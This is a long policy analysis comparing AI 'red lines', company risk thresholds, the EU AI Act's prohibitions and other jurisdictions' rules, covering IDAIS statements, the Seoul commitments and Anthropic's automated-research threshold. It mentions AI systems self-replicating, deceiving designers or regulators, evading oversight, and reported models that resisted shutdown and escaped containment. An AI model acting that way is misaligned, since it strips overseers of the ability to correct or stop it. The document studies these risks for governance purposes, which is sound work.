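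Five days after the meeting, a group of Chinese legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan published a draft national AI law with a similar duty. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reported that the draft required registration and yearly testing of "critical AI systems". These included general-purpose models above a "certain" scale of compute, size or usage, so the draft also gave no specific number. It exempted free open-source models, which participants at the first IDAIS meeting had wanted governments to register. The draft shows that a registration duty fits into a statute with little rewriting. It is not evidence of the statement's influence, because it had 96 articles and work on it had almost certainly begun before the Beijing meeting.

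Registration alone would not prohibit a model that crosses all five lines, so the scientists added that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross any of them. They also proposed that countries should lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate, which would be much harder for governments to accept than a register. They knew the lines were not yet operational and called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

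### Red lines and bottom lines in Chinese

The Chinese title of the Beijing statement translates as "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety" and does not mention red lines. The series does use the literal equivalent, *hongxian* (红线), in its official translations of other statements. Chinese officials also use *hongxian* for domestic policy limits, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep, so the word need not suggest an ultimatum as "red line" can in English. Gu (2025), reporting for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, did not use the word and instead described the Beijing signatories as urging the industry to put a "tightening spell" on AI, a reference to the headband that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel.

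Another common term is *dixian* (底线), or "bottom line", which in Chinese means a minimum that nobody may fall below. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who signed the statement, spoke that month of international bottom lines on AI safety and compared them to the global rules on civil aviation. AI Safety in China speculated that his emphasis might mean Chinese diplomats were open to the idea. Zhang Hongjiang, another signatory, spoke of red lines. Neither man was speaking for the government, which used milder language. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave equal weight to development and security, and asked major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

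The English and Chinese versions of the other statements differ in ways that would matter in a treaty. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reprints the first IDAIS statement in both languages. In the English version, developers "should" demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", but in the Chinese version they "must" do so to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds like a licensing requirement.

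Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR, 2024) posted the English and Chinese versions of a later statement from Venice. The English summary requires developers to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that a system is safe, before they deploy a model above a certain threshold. The corresponding Chinese sentence leaves out the requirement to do this before deployment, and the Chinese text uses three different translations of "safety case", one of which means only "safety report".

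The 2026 statement from London, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) also posted in English and Chinese, defines "non-state actors" differently in each language. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI. The Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private gang that a government secretly hires would fit the English definition but arguably not the Chinese one. The stakes also differ, presumably by mistake. They are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

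### From Oxford to London

Scientists at the first dialogue, held near Oxford in October 2023, recommended red lines but did not list any. Under their proposal, operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. In Beijing, the scientists listed specific red lines but dropped the shutdown requirement.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, added a duty for frontier developers, who "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines "such as" those from Beijing. The scientists also proposed early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, a government could require independent experts to approve the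 safety case before further training or deployment. The red lines still define what to avoid, but the thresholds trigger the duties. The scientists still gave no figures, and a regulator would have to decide which other lines "such as" covers.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about AI deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the meeting's statement as a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Making the red lines verifiable would address one of the main complaints about the Beijing list. Because they would limit what a system does rather than what it is able to do, a regulator would need evidence of behaviour.

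The London statement of April 2026 contains no red lines. Its signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said the delays need not be permanent. This is the most negotiable wording in the series because it names who must act and what happens at the threshold, and because a government can accept a delay more easily than a ban. The scientists may still have supported red lines, since they had returned to them in Shanghai only nine months earlier and the London meeting was about a narrower problem, attacks by people using AI.

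### What reached government texts

Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. Some of its wording is close to that of the limits the scientists drafted in Beijing.

| Subject | Beijing, March 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
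|---|---|---|
| Replication | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | "without explicit human approval or permission" |
| Weapons | Helping "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction | Helping "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators | Evading human oversight, including by "manipulation and deception" |
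| Cyberattacks | Attacks causing serious losses | Absent |
| Power seeking | Increasing power "unduly" | Absent |

The closest match is the phrase "explicit human approval", but the ministers used it differently. The scientists in Beijing wrote that no system "should be able" to replicate without such approval. The ministers in Seoul turned that limit into a description of a danger, writing that they "recognize" such replication could pose severe risks. They also described the weapons conventions as obligations of states, which is legally correct. The wording may not have come from Beijing, since people who test AI models were already discussing "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term the ministers used.

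Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the Seoul summit that consensus on red lines was urgently needed, but the Seoul statement does not use the term. The ministers instead planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced "shared risk thresholds". The press sometimes called these thresholds red lines, as in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

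The Beijing list's influence is less clear in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a later text by TC260, the country's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity. TC260 wrote that AI had shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and that the possible loss of human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also listed deception as a risk. The Beijing list covers self-improvement and deception too, but TC260 had more recent reasons to worry about them, including industry reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke out of containment.

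The signatories' careers may have mattered more than the wording of their statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, to years of work by well-placed Chinese experts, beginning with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Chinese experts who attend international meetings and advise their own government can tell officials about a concern without giving them any text.

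### Should scientists write law?

A defender of the Beijing statement would answer that it was meant to identify the dangers, leaving the legal text to negotiators, who know what their governments will accept. Bengio told the Financial Times, in a report that Today in the Markets reposted, that these were red lines "governments around the world should impose". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for its work on nuclear weapons. Campaigners could also cite the list, as supporters of the Global Call later did.

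The statement's vague wording probably made it easier to sign. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed, and AI Safety in China pointed out that this committed their companies to no concrete safety measures. The only figure in the statement is in its call for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Within weeks, Zhang Hongjiang, a signatory, publicly recommended at least 10 or 15%. If the red lines had included numbers, some signatories might have later favored weaker ones.

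This defence justifies leaving out numbers better than it justifies leaving out whom the red lines bind. The scientists had already written in 2023 that developers should prove their systems safe, and they repeated this in Beijing a few paragraphs below the red lines. Naming developers in the red lines would probably have put off few signatories, and a negotiator who saw only the list would have known whom the scientists wanted to bind.

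## The Seoul commitments: thresholds that companies set for themselves

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which address severe AI risks. Two months earlier, the Beijing scientists had published their red lines without specifying who had to obey them. The ministers in Seoul issued their own statement the day after the companies' agreement. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the companies' text. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

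Each company promised to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also promised to publish a safety framework containing those thresholds before the next summit, in France.

### Why companies could sign

The promise to "set out thresholds" lets each company choose the level. The text contains no figures, and a company may base its thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. Home governments should have a say, but only "as appropriate". A company could therefore make the promise before working out any thresholds.

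The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" allows a company to release a model with a dangerous ability if it adds safeguards. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company can still sell access to it after adding filters that the company considers adequate. The Beijing lines have no such exception for safeguards.

"Would be deemed" does not specify who decides. The companies have to assess whether they have breached their own thresholds, and the text adds that such an assessment "should be possible" but does not name anyone else who should be able to make it. Companies must also explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that they don't.

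In the strictest sentence, two paragraphs later, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is close to a red line, and it specifies both who is bound and what is forbidden. But the company still judges whether its safeguards work, and it may revise its approach as long as it publishes its reasons.

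The commitments define "frontier AI" as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model is no longer covered once rivals overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Developers' record already gave some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. According to Politico, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

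### What the ministers promised

In the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers used weaker language than the companies and did not commit any government to setting a threshold. They "acknowledge" their role, alongside business and academia, in "identifying thresholds" at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They also stated an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration" before the French summit.

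In the UK government press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Her description of the companies' role was stricter than the commitment they had signed, because it left out the option of mitigating the risks.

Governments did not agree on shared thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, although they had a proposal to work from. *AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged them to adopt interim thresholds in words and turn them into numbers later. The thresholds would cover a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself or rewrite its own code, and would include a ceiling on training compute. Regulators of radiation and food had similarly relied on expert consensus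 when they lacked data. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's general declaration, so politics was probably a bigger obstacle than wording.

Some governments have set their own thresholds, though not the kind the ministers described. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used a figure ten times higher. Both figures predate the Seoul summit. They determine which developers have extra duties but do not specify how much risk is too much. The EU's Code of Practice leaves companies to set that limit themselves.

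### Two thresholds for the same danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that automates AI research because they worry that models could start building better models faster than anyone can test or protect against them. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the highest level, "Critical", in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Either the ability or the speed is enough to cross each company's threshold.

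| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | A "superhuman" research scientist agent |
| Speed | Twice the normal rate of progress | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Baseline for speed | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | Progress in 2024 |
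| Evidence of speed | Observed or expected | Sustained for several months |
| Consequence | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published reports | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

The difference in speed is larger than it looks, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice the normal rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At OpenAI's five times the normal rate, the gain over a full year would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. A company moving at three times the normal rate would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be far below OpenAI's. The conversion is rough, since OpenAI counts generations of models and uses a different baseline.

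Some campaigners want to merge such thresholds so they can tell governments that every leading developer already accepts a common minimum. But each company chose its trigger and its consequence together. Combining Anthropic's doubling with OpenAI's halt would produce a rule that neither company has accepted. A rule with the higher trigger and the milder consequence would be easier for both to accept, but it would require little more than security work, tests and reports from a company advancing at five times its 2024 speed. A legislature would probably do better to choose one measure and one baseline itself and require every developer to report against them.

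Read literally, OpenAI's text would let the company resume development once it had specified the safeguards, before putting any in place. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework never defines those safeguards or explains what "superhuman" means for a research agent. It also points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-improvement. The Seoul text calls for companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, found no such explanation from OpenAI.

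### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times. Its 2023 policy had one for autonomous replication, the same danger as the first Beijing red line, and reaching it would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers only further evaluation and preparation, because it no longer thought that the level of ability it had first considered justified the stricter safeguards.

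The same update added a threshold for AI research. By March 2025 this included a figure of roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so the figure represented two years of growth (35 × 35) in one. Outsiders could at least have tried to check it, but the current policy does not contain it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

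A rewrite in February 2026 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures.

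Within months, researchers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. The evaluation nonprofit METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published findings and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it.

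On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended stock market filing and found no separate announcement. On 9 November, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

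The word "expect" is useful in a safety rule because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time that progress appears in test results. But it also makes the rule hard for an outsider to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. A regulator enforcing this threshold would need the power to demand those forecasts, and would still be judging a prediction.

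### What experts wanted from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured expert opinion on arrangements like these. The researchers came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Forty-five people answered an open online consultation, and at least three of them also took the survey.

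Of all 98 statements, the experts most strongly rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also disliked letting companies set them for now and governments later (−1.03), which is roughly what has happened since Seoul. They preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the warning that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

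The survey defined a capability threshold by both a model's abilities and adequate safeguards, and a red line by abilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

| Limit | Should it exist? | What should it be used for? | Should developers pause on crossing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 0.28 | Picking out models for closer scrutiny: 0.68 | Not asked |
| Capability threshold | 1.13 | Showing when a model needs more safeguards: 1.21 | 0.83, if adequate safeguards are not possible |
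| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system: 1.07 | 1.27 |

The experts wanted capability thresholds and red lines about equally, for different purposes. They disagreed about compute more than any other subject in the survey, though they widely agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a system is too risky (1.20).

Support for a pause was clearly higher when the question used the term "red line", even though the question about capability thresholds also assumed that adequate safeguards were unavailable. The term itself may have raised support, or the experts may have pictured more dangerous capabilities when they read it.

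Private-sector participants were less willing to involve outsiders. They gave 0.50 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. They also slightly opposed using compute to select models for scrutiny, which the others favoured. Industry may support thresholds in general but resist the parts that a regulator needs most.

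These averages describe the respondents, about a fifth of whom worked in the private sector. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are.

### Threshold or red line?

The Seoul commitments showed that companies will agree to thresholds, and legislators can then build on what the companies have written. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* connects company frameworks with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A law that requires companies to publish and follow a framework is easier to pass when the largest companies already have one.

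Thresholds can also change as people learn more. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. A permanent ban on models more capable than GPT-2 would have outlawed today's chatbots.

How measurable a threshold is depends on its kind, though supporters cite measurability as an advantage of thresholds generally. Anyone with access to a developer's records can count compute, but compute is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold addresses danger more directly. It might require, for example, that a model raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by no more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate that increase reliably, and the surveyed experts were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Some researchers therefore recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds,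 then basing decisions on capability tests.

Critics reply that a company can move a threshold, or soften its consequences, when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reported that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Defenders answer that these changes are at least public, and several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new version. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow, though it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Outsiders can object to a public change but can't prevent it. A law could keep the flexibility but give a regulator, rather than the company, the power to make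 revisions, much as the chemical weapons treaty lets its members update its lists of chemicals.

Another objection is that a threshold permits everything below it, though a red line does too. Under Anthropic's policy, a speed-up of 1.97 triggers none of the measures attached to a doubling, unless the company expects more to come. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible. Thresholds and red lines differ in what happens beyond them, so a government needs a threshold if it would accept a dangerous ability behind good safeguards, and a prohibition if it would not accept that ability under any conditions.

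Thresholds and prohibitions both have to deal with inconclusive tests. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, which is different from finding them. If a rule says that no model "shall be able to" carry out serious cyberattacks, it is unclear whether such a model breaks it. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has put the burden of proof on the developer, at first by requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A drafter can write that burden into either kind of rule, and it matters most when the tests are weak.

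## Prohibitions in the EU AI Act and in twenty jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes some decisions about acceptable risk away from companies. Article 5 prohibits AI practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and legislators added two more in 2026. None of the ten mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control, the dangers that most worried the scientists in Beijing. The EU relies largely on a code of practice to address those dangers, and the code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

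### How Article 5 is built

*Article 5* opens with "The following AI practices shall be prohibited", without specifying who must comply. That depends on the conduct each entry prohibits. Most entries cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, and the Act defines who does each of these things. A provider develops a system, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a company sells software that reads workers' emotions and an employer installs it, each commits a separate breach. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell into it, under a scope clause reprinted in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

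Each entry then describes a practice and narrows it:

| Practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | They must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | A similar harm test |
| Social scoring | The resulting treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from |
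| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping photos to build face databases | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, and not for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometrics to deduce race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data remains legal |
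| Live facial recognition by police in public | Police may use it where strictly necessary for listed purposes |
| Generating intimate images of real people (added 2026) | Only without the person's consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material (added 2026) | National law may allow it, for example in criminal investigations |

Many of the conditions on these bans are in the definitions of the banned practices, as the purpose test is in the Biological Weapons Convention. For example, consent determines whether the ban on intimate images applies. It is therefore misleading to describe the bans as absolute, as people often do. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, states that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make one of the practices lawful.

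The ban on police facial recognition has the most explicit exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for abduction victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that an annex lists these crimes, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A closed list leaves less room for argument than the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for "law enforcement", which countries disputed for years.

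Phrases such as "significant harm" still need interpreting. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) came out two days after the first bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what such phrases mean. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, advises on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

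The penalties are much clearer. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### One ban, element by element

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus mostly eased or postponed rules. It moved the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards were not ready. But it also added the two newest prohibitions to Article 5. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*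 (2026). They could start this soon presumably because companies can stop selling nudification apps without a technical standard.

The ban on intimate images in point (ba) of Article 5(1) has four elements. The explanations of these elements come from the recitals, the paragraphs that set out a law's reasons and help courts interpret it.

| Element | Wording | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "Placing on the market", "putting into service" or "use" | Providers supply the system and deployers use it |
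| Output | "Realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | The face, voice or body must be credible, even if the setting is absurd; cartoons don't count |
| Person shown | An "identifiable natural person", with intimate parts visible or in "sexually explicit activities" | Invented people don't count |
| Missing consent | "Freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" | The person must agree to this image being generated or altered |

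On their own, these elements might outlaw any general image generator that somebody could trick into producing a nude picture of a neighbour. The Omnibus therefore makes a provider liable only if the system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

A regulator investigating a general-purpose chatbot would have to produce the forbidden output repeatedly, show that the provider should have expected it, and compare the provider's safeguards with the best available. Such safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The provider's safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A provider would therefore probably not be liable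 just because a skilled user had retrained a downloaded model to remove its protections.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output is not a breach. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses AI to "undress" a classmate in a photo may therefore fall under criminal law rather than the Act.

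The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, generally supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A national authority would usually supervise a small app built on another company's model.

The word "intended" works roughly like "specifically designed" in the blinding laser protocol. The test of foreseeable and reproducible output goes further than the protocol because it also covers abilities nobody planned. It is close to a capability limit with an exception for good safeguards. The Seoul commitments have a similar exception, but here a regulator can overrule the company. The test sets no minimum rate, so a regulator could call an output "reproducible" if it appears once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

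Much of the language comes from existing EU law. The description of consent follows data protection law, and the ban on child sexual abuse material uses the definition in a 2011 directive. Regulators have worked with both for years, so this wording is the domestic equivalent of agreed language in diplomacy.

At the London meeting in December 2025, experts had discussed a blunter version, recorded by The Future Society, that publicly deployed advanced systems "must not be able to generate" child sexual abuse material. Under that wording, a system would violate the prohibition if a determined attacker succeeded even once, whatever its safeguards. The law adds exceptions for police investigations and for testers, who may have to try to produce the material to check whether a system complies.

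There is no evidence that this proposal led to the law, and a scandal over AI-generated sexualised images is a likelier cause. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened formal investigations into them. Legislators were also banning something that few companies would defend in public.

On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, and the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But a fine based on turnover may do little to deter an operator with no staff or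 assets in Europe.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that legislators rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the Act's existing review procedure. It adds that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The laser protocol avoided that gap by banning transfers.

### The Code of Practice: a limit the developer defines

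The EU AI Act treats the gravest risks differently, by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, manage the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, although the provider can argue otherwise.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers risks such as major accidents, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider defines an unacceptable level of risk and commits not to proceed beyond it.

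If two developers' models give a novice the same help with making a nerve agent, the developers' own commitments may still require different responses. A developer that has defined any significant help as unacceptable has to stop, while one that has ruled out only help that gets past its filters may continue if those filters work well. A ban in Article 5 would apply the same test to both.

The Code also has less legal weight than its detail suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it binds only its signatories. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes, on the ground that they have "limited legal effect". Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

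The Code is still stronger than the Seoul commitments because a regulator can enforce the duties it explains. The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses to sign the Code remains subject to the Act. But the Office could not cite a red line set by legislators, so it would have to argue that the developer had managed its risks badly.

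### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Few other governments have drawn such a line either. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty of what they call AI middle powers, which host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI. The twenty are the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

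In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, bills, guidance and strategies on general-purpose AI. They found 101 relevant documents and extracted every provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, usually making one record for each section of a document. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

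The researchers found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by what they target:

| Target | Number | In binding law | Names a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| An outcome | 13 | Not given | Not given |

None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The 24 capability limits therefore share the main weakness of the Beijing red lines, and most are also soft law. The United Arab Emirates has ten of them, Australia six and India three, and all three countries tend to use "should" in their prohibitions.

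The EU and Brazil use much firmer wording. Schwab and colleagues found phrases such as "shall not" in 28 of the EU's 29 prohibitions and 12 of Brazil's 14. Japan and Taiwan mostly write that someone "must" take a particular precaution. Under that wording, a company required to install a filter complies by installing it, even if the filter fails and the harm occurs.

These verbs are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

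The study also separates absolute bans from conditional ones. About 90% of the EU's prohibitions are conditional. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore have only two or three prohibitions each, all absolute, though Chile's are in a bill that has not passed, and France and Germany also apply the EU's rules. Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 name no way to detect a breach. On the paper's figures, about half of the other 88 prohibitions also name none.

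Schwab and colleagues head this finding "Strict prohibitions are the least enforced", which goes too far, since they studied texts and did not observe enforcement. Many absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which seldom explain how the police will discover an offence. This omission matters more in an ethics charter, which no police force enforces. It would matter even more in a ban on a hidden capability, because no victim could report the breach until somebody had used the capability.

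Overall, 56% of the prohibitions contain nothing about detection. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight provisions, assign monitoring to anyone else. These outside monitors include police in Taiwan, a procuring ministry in Japan and a returning officer in Singapore, but no AI safety institute.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results are not representative of the world. They left out military and national security rules, many of which are secret. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look thorough. Because they counted by section, a long law with many sections can produce more "prohibitions" than a short, strict one. The paper is a working draft, and its data stop at 30 July 2026.

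### Four ways to word loss of control

The study's best illustration of the drafting problem is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. Schwab and colleagues found it in four forms:

| Text | What it limits | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics texts in the Emirates | AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people | A flat statement of principle |
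| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Self-replication; systems also need a real-time "kill switch" | Technical controls |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Critical actions that an AI system takes without human approval | An approval procedure |
| EU Code of Practice | Going ahead when the developer's own risk limit says stop | A duty on the developer's decisions |

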